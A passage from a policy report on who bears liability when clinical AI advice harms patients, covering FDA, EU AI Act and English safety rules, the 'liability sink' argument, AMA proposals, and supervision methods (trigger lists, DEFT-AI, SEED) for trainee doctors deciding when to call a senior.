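Courts decide who should pay only after a patient has been harmed. Regulators can assign some duties earlier by deciding what a developer must show before selling a tool and what a hospital must arrange before staff use it. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) calls the US rules a "patchwork" and notes that most apply to AI in every sector without mentioning health care. European rules are more systematic, but the most relevant ones have not yet taken effect.

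| Rule or body | Where | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support software | US | Issued January 2026, not legally binding |
| AI Act duties for AI in medical devices | EU | Due 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act duties for emergency patient triage | EU | Due 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | EU | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
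| Clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | England | Mandatory |
| National commission on AI regulation in healthcare | UK | Took evidence until February 2026, recommendations due the same year |

### When American software escapes device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. The developer of a device has duties to the regulator, such as reporting serious injuries. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support software that meets four conditions:

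1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

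The fourth condition substitutes the clinician's review for the regulator's. The FDA expects developers to meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its recommendations. The agency previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. In the January 2026 guidance, it says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

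The FDA still regards software that gives time-critical alerts, such as warnings of possible sepsis or stroke, as a device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine its reasoning. In the 3 a.m. case, the hospital's predictive model would probably count as a device if its purpose is to raise urgent alarms. The AI adviser might not, provided that its developer intends it for non-urgent questions and it shows its sources. Because the exemption depends mainly on the developer's intended use, the adviser could be exempt even if a tired trainee asks it an urgent question.

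The law refers to a "health care professional" without specifying their level of experience. This is a weakness, because the exemption assumes that the user can judge the basis for a recommendation. Juniors in the anaesthesia experiment missed most of the planted errors, and doctors in the Imperial simulation looked at the explanations hardly any more when the advice was dangerous. Clinicians who are given the basis for a recommendation may therefore not review it, or be able to. A developer can name a tool's intended users, so it could restrict the tool to attendings or require residents to discuss its output with an attending, but the four conditions do not oblige it to do either.

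### Oversight and product liability in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the developer and the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI. Most software medical devices that inform diagnosis or treatment fall into this category because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The developer must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias as something the overseer must be able to stay aware of.

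Under the EU AI Act, a hospital, as deployer, must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them support. That wording comes closest of any in the device rules to distinguishing a trainee from a senior doctor. A first-year doctor who has had the training may still lack the competence to recognise a subtle mistake or the authority to cancel a protocol. The Act doesn't require the overseer to be senior, though, so a hospital could name a first-year doctor if it could defend that choice.

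The authority requirement could matter more in practice than the training requirement. Melissa Beebe, the Californian nurse, could follow a sepsis alert on her own but needed a doctor's approval to override it. A European hospital with the same rule could hardly name the nurse as the overseer. It would have to name the doctor and make sure that the nurse could reach one at night.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but amendments agreed in 2026, known as the digital omnibus, delayed them by a year. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. If that proposal becomes law, the oversight duties may apply to hospitals only through the device rules, or not at all.

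EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, into national law. The directive makes developers liable for defective software, including AI, whether or not the software comes with hardware. The injured person does not have to prove negligence, and a court can order a developer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult, the court can presume either one once the claimant has shown it to be likely.

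Those last provisions address a problem raised by Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School. According to Medical Brief, he told journalists that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused a poor outcome. Patients in the EU will still have to persuade a court that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong answer may not be enough to prove this if the tool is usually right and carries clear warnings.

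If the morphine overdose in the 3 a.m. case had happened in an EU hospital, with a defective AI adviser that went on sale in 2027, the developer could not reduce what it owed the family by showing that the doctor should have caught the error. It might later recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The directive therefore gives the family a second party to sue without making the doctor less careful or less liable. It does not cover clinicians' own negligence, so it does not distinguish trainees from seniors. A companion directive would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

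### Safety cases in England

Two clinical safety standards cover health software in English hospitals, and both long predate current AI tools. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the software. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with suitable experience.

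A hazard log is a good way to address missed escalation before anyone is hurt. The safety officer could record the hazard that a foundation doctor, reassured by the AI adviser, does not phone the registrar. The hospital would then have to reduce that risk, perhaps with a rule that a nurse's unresolved concern always goes to the registrar, whatever the tool advises. But the standards let assessors choose which hazards to record, and do not require them to treat juniors and seniors separately. The standards also do little to control a chatbot that a doctor opens on a personal phone, because the hospital never installed it. The RCP's survey suggests that this is common.

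The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In a call for evidence that closed on 2 February 2026, the MHRA asked how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. This is the right question for trainees, provided that the commission considers them separately from other individuals.

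Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that, under NHS England's guidance, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI support. They add that developers have a commercial reason to favour this arrangement, because a product is cheaper and quicker to bring to market as clinical support than as a diagnostic system.

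### The liability sink

Lawton and colleagues, a group of doctors, lawyers and safety researchers from Bradford and York, argue that a clinician using an AI system can absorb liability that belongs partly to others, much as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, had earlier called the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

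The argument for sharing liability starts from the usual design, in which software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it. The clinician did not build the system, usually did not buy it, and cannot inspect how it reached its answer. A doctor might follow a tool's advice to start insulin without knowing that the tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The doctor signs the prescription, but other people chose the training data, set the threshold and decided to deploy the tool, and the patient may never learn their names.

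Claimants also have practical reasons to sue the clinician rather than the developer. Negligence claims against doctors are familiar, and the employer can afford to pay. To sue a developer under the UK's 1987 Act, a claimant has to prove a defect inside an opaque system, which requires expensive experts. Even if a court accepts that the software is a product, it judges the software as originally supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A clinician or hospital that pays can seek a contribution from the developer, but faces the same difficulties, and a contract with the developer may rule out such a claim.

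"Blame sink" would describe the position of salaried British doctors better than "liability sink". An NHS trust pays the damages, but usually because someone has found that its doctor was negligent, and that finding can lead to regulatory action or affect the doctor's personal life. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Clinicians usually recover partly by learning what went wrong, which is harder when nobody can explain the AI's part in the error. American doctors with their own insurance may also bear more of the financial burden.

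The argument applies better to trainees than to the consultants it is usually made about. Trainees have even less say in what a hospital buys, and they move between hospitals often enough to face a new set of tools several times during training. They are also more likely to be at the bedside at night. However, a trainee has someone to call, which a consultant often does not. Giving the registrar a full account passes on much of the responsibility, so escalation protects the trainee partly by putting the registrar at risk of becoming the liability sink instead.

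The argument is weaker when the error is obvious. A doctor doesn't need to know how an AI adviser works to recognise that a morphine dose is far too high, and one who prescribes it has made their own mistake as well as acting on someone else's.

### Information instead of recommendations

The same group tested some alternatives in a project funded by the MPS Foundation, which belongs to the organisation behind Medical Protection and so shares its interest in spreading liability. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper by Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), reports the project's results. The "off-switch" is the clinician's last defence, which is to stop using the tool.

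The researchers wrote three consultations about whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin and three about whether a pregnant woman should have a caesarean section. NHS clinicians worked through the three from their own specialty, with actors as patients and a mock AI tool whose outputs the team had prepared. One of the six arrangements had no AI. In three, the AI gave the clinician only a recommendation, only information such as risk scores, or both. In the other two, the AI also talked to the patient. A second set of clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate, roughly imitating the Bolam test.

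The clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having the statistics, and one thought it would speed up the clinic. A bare recommendation made a complicated choice look simple, and several felt uneasy when they disagreed with it. One diabetes doctor reported "a lack of confidence" that lasted into later consultations. When asked who would be liable for a bad outcome, they gave answers such as "Me". An Alan Turing Institute survey cited in the white paper had found that only 30 percent of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible when an AI system contributed to a mistake. These findings are compatible, since clinicians may be sure they will be blamed without knowing who else is responsible.

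The white paper makes seven recommendations. Under the two most important, tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations until the UK has revised its product liability law. Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians remain liable but share that liability with the people who designed, built, supplied and installed the system. They note that the EU's reform of its product liability directive will not apply to the UK's regime.

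Their other recommendations mostly concern work done before a consultation. Developers should teach clinicians what the tool is for, where it has been tested, what data it was trained on and what its thresholds are. They should design the tool with clinicians and adjust how much information it shows. Clinicians should decide for themselves whether to tell a patient about the tool, with guidance from their employer. Nobody should regard the AI as a "senior colleague" whom clinicians are expected to defer to.

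That last recommendation has the most to offer trainees, although the study included only clinicians experienced enough to make independent decisions in their specialty. They could use a risk score for a ruptured womb because they already knew how to act on it. Giving a first-year doctor a list of risks instead of a plan may not make them any safer, and they may need a plan more than an experienced clinician does. The best output for that doctor might instead be a prompt to phone the registrar and a list of what the registrar will want to know, though the project did not test such a tool.

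The proposal also relies on a firmer boundary between information and recommendation than exists. A deterioration score is information, yet NEWS specifies whom the nurse should call at a score of 7. Few doctors would do nothing after reading "Risk of leak: high", even though it doesn't recommend a scan. Meanwhile, American policy has moved in the opposite direction, since the FDA's new guidance makes it easier to sell a tool that gives a single recommendation.

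### Knowing when to trust the tool

*Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* (Healthcare in Europe, 2025) summarises a *JAMA Health Forum* brief by a group from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin. The group predicts that liability will depend on whom people consider at fault when AI makes a mistake, and that people will expect physicians to know when to trust it and when to override it. Shefali Patil, a member of the group, says this expectation forces doctors "to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain". The group thinks the strain could lead to burnout and more errors.

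The Imperial experiment gives some idea of how demanding this expectation is. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, doctors who behaved like those in the experiment would make the right choice about 722 times in 1,000. Some of their "wrong" choices would do no harm, because a doctor who rejects one acceptable dose may well choose another. But these doctors had intensive care experience and were judging advice that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. If every wrong judgement about the AI's advice counted as a lapse, competent doctors would commit several lapses a week.

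Advice and regulation can add to the burden on junior clinicians. According to AuntMinnie, Price and colleagues urge physicians to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it. The AMA says the final text of a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. Both requests are sensible for a department head choosing a product, but a resident on a night shift has no access to the data that would show whether a sepsis model works less well for Black patients. What counts as a reasonable effort ought to reflect that.

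The Johns Hopkins and Texas group proposes that hospitals help physicians learn when and how to use AI, and study errors as an organisation instead of concentrating on individual performance. For trainees, this could mean a weekly meeting at which seniors review recent overrides, including those that turned out to be mistaken. *Healthcare in Europe* does not describe any test of such support, so its effect on errors or burnout is still uncertain.

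### Why a clinician should still answer for the decision

If doctors knew that the developer would take the blame, some might check the AI's advice less. A clinician is often the only person who can see both the advice and the patient, and can notice, for example, that the patient looks grey. Holding doctors accountable gives them a reason to use what they see, and to call for help when that isn't enough to decide.

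This is a good argument, but it has limits. Fear of blame can make a doctor check a dose, but it can't help them recognise an error they lack the knowledge to see. Checking by clinicians may also come too late in the process, because the developer can correct a faulty threshold once for every hospital, whereas clinicians have to catch its consequences one patient at a time. None of the experiments on AI advice varied the doctors' legal exposure, so we don't know how much liability increases checking, or whether it leads doctors to call seniors more often or only to write longer notes.

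Patients also have a reason to want clinicians to remain liable. Cohen told reporters that the parties to an AI claim may each blame another. A family that can sue the hospital over what its staff did has a defendant it can identify and a type of claim that lawyers understand. If Parliament shielded doctors without reforming product liability, the law would be fairer to doctors, but some families would lose the easier claim and be left with a much harder one.

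Patients can keep their right to compensation without the person first blamed bearing all the liability. The hospital could pay the family and then recover a share from the developer, so the family would not be involved in the dispute over how to divide liability. Smith and Fotheringham, whose work Lawton and colleagues discuss, propose instead that clinicians and developers pay into a common insurance scheme according to risk. Under either arrangement, the trainee should still have to explain the decision. This is a burden on the trainee, but it also helps the hospital find out if its AI system repeatedly advises clinicians to wait.

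### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, published a framework on 29 October 2026 that gives legislators a detailed argument for sharing liability. Physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI tools would each have distinct responsibilities. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the framework as building on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI. The AMA thinks it unfair to make doctors the last safeguard against tools that they mostly had no part in building or installing, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

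In November the AMA adopted a policy that turns this into requests for federal and state law, as Bettelheim reports. It fits with earlier AMA principles, described by Nashville Medical News, that place liability on whoever is best positioned to know an AI system's risks and to prevent harm. Together they would assign failures roughly as follows:

| What goes wrong | Who should bear it, according to the AMA |
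|---|---|
| A product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended | The developer or vendor, and possibly a health system that required its use |
| An organisation requires staff to use a particular product, and the product causes a harmful error | The hospital, health system, insurer or vendor that imposed the requirement |
| An autonomous system fails or misdiagnoses | Its developer |

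The policy would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. In one of the AMA's examples, which is close to the work of a trainee on call, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify what went into it.

The shield's reach depends largely on what "as intended" means. Some software falls outside FDA regulation partly because the developer intends a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. A developer could argue that a doctor who accepted a recommendation without such a review did not use the product as intended and so is not protected. Protection would then be weakest for tools that no regulator has examined, especially for a trainee who tried to review the recommendation but did not know enough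 to see the flaw. Legislators could avoid this by protecting any physician who made the checks that someone at their stage of training could reasonably make, including calling a senior. The reported policy refers to physicians in general, without distinguishing them by stage of training.

The rule on mandated tools has a similar gap. It works well when a hospital orders everyone to use one product, but most pressure on trainees is less formal. An attending may expect the resident to have "run it through the AI" before phoning, or a ward may have so few registrars that the AI adviser is the only quick source of an answer. In either case, the hospital could truthfully say it never required anyone to use the tool. A policy written for physicians also does little for nurses, who were the ones under orders to follow an alert in both of the American sepsis cases.

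The AMA's statements about physicians' role are in tension with its wish to shield them from liability for hidden defects in AI. In June 2026 it called for "meaningful physician oversight" of AI, whether the AI supports a clinical decision or an insurance review. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, a speaker said that physicians using AI should understand "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". These positions are compatible, but a group that asks for the final word on patient care will struggle to persuade a legislature that its members should not answer for what they decide. The AMA is also lobbying on behalf of members who would save money if others paid more of the liability.

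### Contracts and insurance

Hospitals and developers can shift much of this liability between themselves by contract. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. As an invented example, suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 70 percent responsible and the hospital 30 percent. If the hospital's contract requires it to cover the developer's losses from the tool, the hospital pays the whole million. If the contract instead requires the developer to cover the hospital's losses, the developer pays it all. The patient gets the same amount in every case, as long as whoever has to pay is solvent.

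The court's finding of 70 percent would therefore not change what the developer pays, and would give it little reason to improve the product. A resident is not a party to such a contract and will probably never see it. But if the hospital has agreed to pay the full cost, its lawyers may take more interest in whether the resident followed the tool's instructions.

Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that a small AI company may be unable to pay damages, but it doesn't make the company liable. The insurer pays only when the company owes damages, and the company owes nothing if the patient can't prove a defect or the licence has left every decision to the doctor. The AMA's insurance proposal would therefore achieve little without its liability proposal.

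Developers and hospitals disagree about who should monitor AI software once it is in use. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, Bettelheim reports, because they find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. Developers and hospitals each have part of the information, since developers can compare results across hospitals but only the hospital knows whether a resident could reach anyone after an alert at 2 a.m.

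### Agents and an insured prescriber

The dispute is sharper over AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only advising. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference in New York that health systems and the leading AI laboratories are in "a standoff" over who will control the agents and take responsibility for them. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports Anderson's statement that in most US states the provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Health systems are "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk work. They fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and that clinicians may not know why it acted as it did. Anderson is describing the hospitals' side, and the laboratories might describe the standoff differently.

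An AI agent changes the liability sink argument because there may be no clinician involved closely enough to take the blame. Lawton and colleagues expected in 2024 that fully autonomous systems would test the law for this reason. Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, which come close to full autonomy, and has obtained malpractice insurance of the kind doctors carry. According to Tanner, Anderson sees the insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of liability, and says that Utah is considering shared liability.

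Prescription renewals are a relatively easy place to start insuring AI agents. A doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the company can count how often renewals go wrong, which an insurer needs to know before setting a price. An agent that decided whether a surgical patient could wait until morning would be much harder to insure. The harm might come from the agent failing to call a doctor, and the insurer would have almost no records from which to estimate how often that happens.

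Even an insured agent will pass some cases to a person, and on a ward at night that person is likely to be a trainee. Lawton and colleagues write that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact. This was too late for the driver to do anything, though in a country such as the UK the driver would probably still be liable. Similarly, a hospital agent that monitors a patient for six hours and then pages the first-year doctor may hand over liability along with the patient. None of the rules or proposals described here sets a minimum time for that handover or requires the agent to page the registrar instead.

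## Guidance on when to call, when to defer and what to record

New liability rules may eventually change who pays when AI advice harms a patient, but the first-year doctor in the 3 a.m. case has to decide that night whether to phone the registrar. Guidance on such decisions comes from professional regulators, the organisations that defend doctors against claims, and training programmes. It mostly covers who must answer for a decision made with AI, and rarely specifies when a trainee who has used AI must still call someone.

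### What regulators and training programmes require

In the UK, the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* applies existing professional standards to AI. Doctors must work within the limits of their competence and raise concerns about any tool that may put patients at risk. The GMC also expects developers and employers to remain responsible for their part, such as testing and updating the tool, although it doesn't regulate developers.

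The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, is more demanding. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it says doctors who follow AI advice should be able to give a rationale, and without one they may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Doctors who depart from the advice should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. The FSMB also wants doctors to know about a tool's design and training data. Payne reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024) that the doctor remains responsible even when the hospital supplied the AI.

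The FSMB represents 71 boards, and its report does not bind them, according to JD Supra. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026) says the workgroup will draft recommendations or model guidelines, concentrating on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician. A resident with an AI adviser is a different problem, because the resident supervises the tool while also needing supervision.

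The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residency programmes, requires each programme to decide which events oblige residents to contact a supervisor. Residents must also know the limits of their authority. The rule does not mention AI. *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (ACGME, 2026), a proposed revision that would take effect in July 2028, would give residents ready access to "decision support materials", a phrase broad enough to include an AI adviser. Comments on the proposal closed on 23 October (ACGME, 2026).

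The Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates doctors, is more practical about what they can know. In *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), it asks only for a general understanding of a tool's purpose and limitations. It also tells doctors to use AI only where they are competent and can interpret the output accurately. Taken literally, that advice would stop trainees from relying on an AI adviser for the questions they ought to take to a senior, though the Council does not draw this conclusion.

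WMed's *Residents and Fellows*, from an American medical school, is unusual among the training programmes in connecting AI with escalation. It says that when AI contributes to a clinical decision, residents should use it under the guidance of supervising faculty and take questions or concerns to them. But residents decide for themselves what counts as a concern, and they may not raise one if the AI's answer has already reassured them.

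| Source | Operative words | Recording AI advice | Calling a senior after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMC | Doctors are "responsible for the decisions they take" | Nothing specific | No rule |
| FSMB | AI results "cannot be ignored" | How the doctor used the output, and why they departed from it | No rule |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | "AI is not a substitute for your clinical judgement" | AI use that influences a decision, and reasons for any significant departure | No rule |
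| ACGME | Programmes "must set guidelines for circumstances and events" that require contact | Outside this rule | Each programme chooses the events |
| WMed | Residents are accountable for "escalating questions or concerns to supervising clinicians" | Required in some settings | Yes, if the resident has a question or concern |

The defence organisations also put the responsibility on the doctor. Medical Protection says that clinicians who use AI tools "remain responsible for the decisions they make". Nazem (2026), writing for the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, says that if an AI-drafted discharge summary leaves out something important, accountability rests with "the clinician whose name is attached to the record". In a hospital, that clinician is often a trainee.

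Medical Protection has published two checklists, INFORMED for making decisions with AI and RECORDS for documenting them. Its adviser Rattan (2025) questions the assumption behind INFORMED in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, arguing that tired and biased clinicians are unreliable safeguards and may become the weak link as AI improves. Rattan still thinks the AI of 2025 was too fragile to use without clinicians as a safeguard.

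### Lists of events that require a call

Trigger lists are more useful at 3 a.m. because they name the events after which a trainee must phone. The best known came from the chiefs of surgery at four Harvard teaching hospitals, whom the insurer CRICO brought together. CRICO had found communication failures in 70 percent of surgical malpractice cases. According to CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm*, attendings often did not know that a patient had changed, because residents had delayed the call or decided against it. The chiefs put their triggers on a card. Versions from CRICO (2021), CRICO (2022) and MDedge include:

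- any critical change in the patient's condition, generally within an hour of the resident's evaluation
- cardiac arrest, a new abnormal heart rhythm or unstable circulation
- a significant neurological change or a major wound complication
- an unplanned intubation or blood transfusion
- a move into or out of intensive care, or discharge from hospital
- a medication or treatment error that needs an intervention
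- a trainee's feeling that the situation is more complicated than they can manage
- a request from a nurse, another doctor or the patient to contact the attending

The chiefs' main message was that a resident who has to check the card should call.

*Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* helps explain why they thought a card necessary. In that 2009 study, residents had not told the attending about 26 of 80 critical events. The residents thought that 61 of the 80 did not require a call for safe care. When they discussed an event with the attending, the attending changed the plan in 18 of 54 cases. The residents said that every attending they reached was receptive, so they seem to have held back mainly because they saw no need to call, not because they feared the response. The totals don't prove that the residents misjudged this, because all 18 changes could have come from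 the 19 events that they thought required a call.

After the hospitals introduced the guidelines, residents failed to report only 1 of 47 critical events, according to MDedge. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and it was based on calls rather than patient outcomes. Residents made about 30 more calls for every 100 critical events. If attendings changed the plan as often as before, about 10 of those 30 calls would have changed it. The true number was probably lower, since residents were likely already calling about the events that worried them most.

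Other programmes have similar lists. Penn Medicine's includes "any concern by a trainee" that a situation exceeds what they can manage. UCSF's *When to Notify an Attending Policy* adds cases where there is concern that the patient needs an operation, or where the patient or family wants to speak to the attending. CRICO warns in its *July Safety Salute* against reading its triggers as a standard of care, so missing one does not automatically make a resident negligent.

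None of these triggers depends on an AI score. Each is enough by itself to require a call, so a low score can't cancel it. The list doesn't cover a patient who has a high score but meets no other trigger, unless the hospital adds the AI alert as a trigger. Auckland's critical care doctors have a similar arrangement for a simpler measure, the early warning score. In the DCCM Handbook's *Code Calls*, either a high early warning score or clinical concern can lead to an emergency call.

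The lists are most vulnerable where they rely on judgement. A blood transfusion is a trigger regardless of the AI's advice, but the AI can persuade a trainee that a change is not "significant" or that the case is manageable after all, so the trigger is not met. The items that depend on a trainee's unease are also the ones most likely to prompt a call about a patient like the man in the 3 a.m. case.

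### DEFT-AI and the loss of skills

Supervisors want trainees to call about the right patients and to manage more patients alone. Douglas Smink, who led the surgical residency at one of the Harvard hospitals, described both aims in The Wall Street Journal's *A Better Safety Net for Young Doctors* (2016). An AI adviser may interfere with both aims if trainees stop judging for themselves which patients they can manage.

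Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, describe three risks that AI use poses to doctors' skills: deskilling (losing a skill they once had), never-skilling (failing to develop it) and mis-skilling (learning the AI's errors or biases as if they were correct). They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

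Deskilling is the easiest to detect, according to *AI as Teammate* (2026), because assessors can compare a doctor with their own earlier performance. It builds up through many acts of delegation, each of which may be sensible, and in principle the remedy is to resume the practice. A trainee who has had an AI adviser since medical school may have no earlier unaided performance to compare.

Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a guide for hospital doctors who teach, describes the best-known evidence that using AI may weaken clinicians' own skills. At four Polish centres, very experienced endoscopists began using AI during colonoscopies. Three months later, their detection rate in colonoscopies without AI was about 20 percent lower in relative terms. Because the study compared results over time, it can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. It also covered only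 experts looking for lesions. AI could plausibly keep trainees from learning when to call, but nobody appears to have measured this.

Mis-skilling could affect escalation. Suppose an AI adviser tells a resident to wait before escalating in five cases where the patient is grey and clammy, and all five patients recover. The resident may conclude that such patients can usually wait, though five cases are far too few to show that.

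DEFT-AI is the method that Abdulnour and colleagues propose for supervising a learner who has used AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* sets out the conversation as follows:

1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks for the trainee's own reasoning before hearing what the AI said. The supervisor then asks which prompts the trainee used, and whether the answer changed their mind.
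2. **Evidence.** The trainee gives the evidence for and against the diagnosis. The supervisor also asks how the AI might have reached its answer and what its known weaknesses are for this kind of question.
3. **Feedback.** The trainee reflects on gaps in their knowledge, on possible biases and on how they used the tool, with the supervisor's guidance.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor teaches whatever the conversation showed to be missing, about medicine or about AI.
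5. **AI recommendation.** The supervisor says how the trainee should use AI in future, from supervised practice to independent use with self-monitoring.

For high-risk work, the method favours the "centaur" style, in which the trainee hands the AI a defined task but makes the diagnosis and the plan. In the "cyborg" style, the trainee and the AI work together on every step, which is quicker but makes it harder to tell what the trainee can do alone.

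Ochsner shortens DEFT-AI to three questions for ward rounds: what did you ask, how did you verify the answer, and how did it change your thinking? It allows three minutes per presentation, or 45 minutes for 15 patients, and expects this to replace existing habits rather than add to the round. The questions don't cover whether the trainee considered calling anyone before asking the AI. A supervisor could easily add that question, and the answers would help fill the gap in the research on trainees.

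If a trainee sees the AI's answer before forming a view, a conversation the next morning can't make their judgement independent. Ochsner therefore recommends a "commit-then-consult" rule, under which trainees settle on their own view before they ask the AI. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* similarly suggests using AI after forming an initial hypothesis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* treats this order as part of DEFT-AI.

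No published trial appears to have tested DEFT-AI, but teachers have begun to adopt it. Medical Brief describes it as a conceptual framework drawing on more than 70 earlier publications. AAAAI (2026), the American allergy specialists' society, recommends it for supervising fellows. *From authoring to editing* uses its three risks to plan how trainees should learn to check AI-drafted notes.

The closest test is a randomised trial with 45 first-year ultrasound residents in China, *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*. One group studied from textbooks and medical websites, another used only ChatGPT, and a third used ChatGPT but spent one study hour a week with an attending who evaluated and corrected its answers. The third group did best, with no extra study time. This supports having a senior correct the AI, but the residents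 were studying, not deciding at night whether to phone someone. A wider review by Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues (2026), *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, similarly concludes that the evidence supports AI teaching tools only as an addition to human supervision.

### A proposal for disagreements with AI

DEFT-AI covers any use of AI by a learner, while *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) deals with cases where the learner and the AI disagree. Heslin, an emergency physician in New York State, proposes four stages, called SEED. The supervisor and learner first *surface* the disagreement by stating both assessments. They *explore* which facts the learner gave most weight to and which the AI used or lacked. They *evaluate* how confident the learner is and what would follow if either view were wrong. They then *decide*,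 document the decision and plan the follow-up.

In one of Heslin's invented cases, a resident wants to send a 68-year-old man with pneumonia home with antibiotics. The AI recommends admission because it puts the chance that home treatment will fail at 23 percent. To choose between home and hospital, the resident also needs to know how often treatment would fail in hospital, which that figure doesn't show. In the other case, a student wants to send home a woman with chest pain, and the AI again recommends admission.

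In both cases the AI is more cautious than the learner, so a learner who defers to it risks keeping the patient in hospital unnecessarily. In the 3 a.m. case the AI is less cautious, and the man could die if the doctor defers to it. SEED's questions still help there, particularly the one about consequences. An unnecessary call would take a few minutes of the registrar's time, whereas waiting would delay treatment by two hours if the man has a leak.

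SEED is also untested, and Heslin asks for research on whether it is feasible and helps learners. Its main practical weakness at night is that it requires a conversation with a supervisor, whom the trainee has to phone.

### The 3 a.m. case as a series of actions

The following steps put this guidance together for the first-year doctor. No regulator has issued them in this form.

1. **Form a judgement before asking the AI.** The doctor examined the man and was unsure. That counts as a judgement, and a single line in the notes would preserve it: "Cause unclear, could be a leak." If the doctor has already asked, they should write down what they thought beforehand without improving it.
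2. **Go back to the patient.** The doctor should examine the abdomen, the wound and any drain again, check how much urine he has passed, and ask the nurse exactly what has changed since midnight.
3. **Apply the call criteria.** A NEWS of 2 does not require a call. But at Penn a trainee's concern that the case is beyond them does, and at UCSF so does a concern that the patient needs an operation. Under the Harvard triggers, the nurse can settle it by asking for the attending. One criterion is enough.
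4. **Phone the registrar.** The doctor should start with the nurse's concern and their own findings, then report the scores and the AI's suggestion. UCLA Health notes that seeing AI information immediately can bias a doctor's interpretation, and the same may happen to a registrar who hears "the AI says wait" first.
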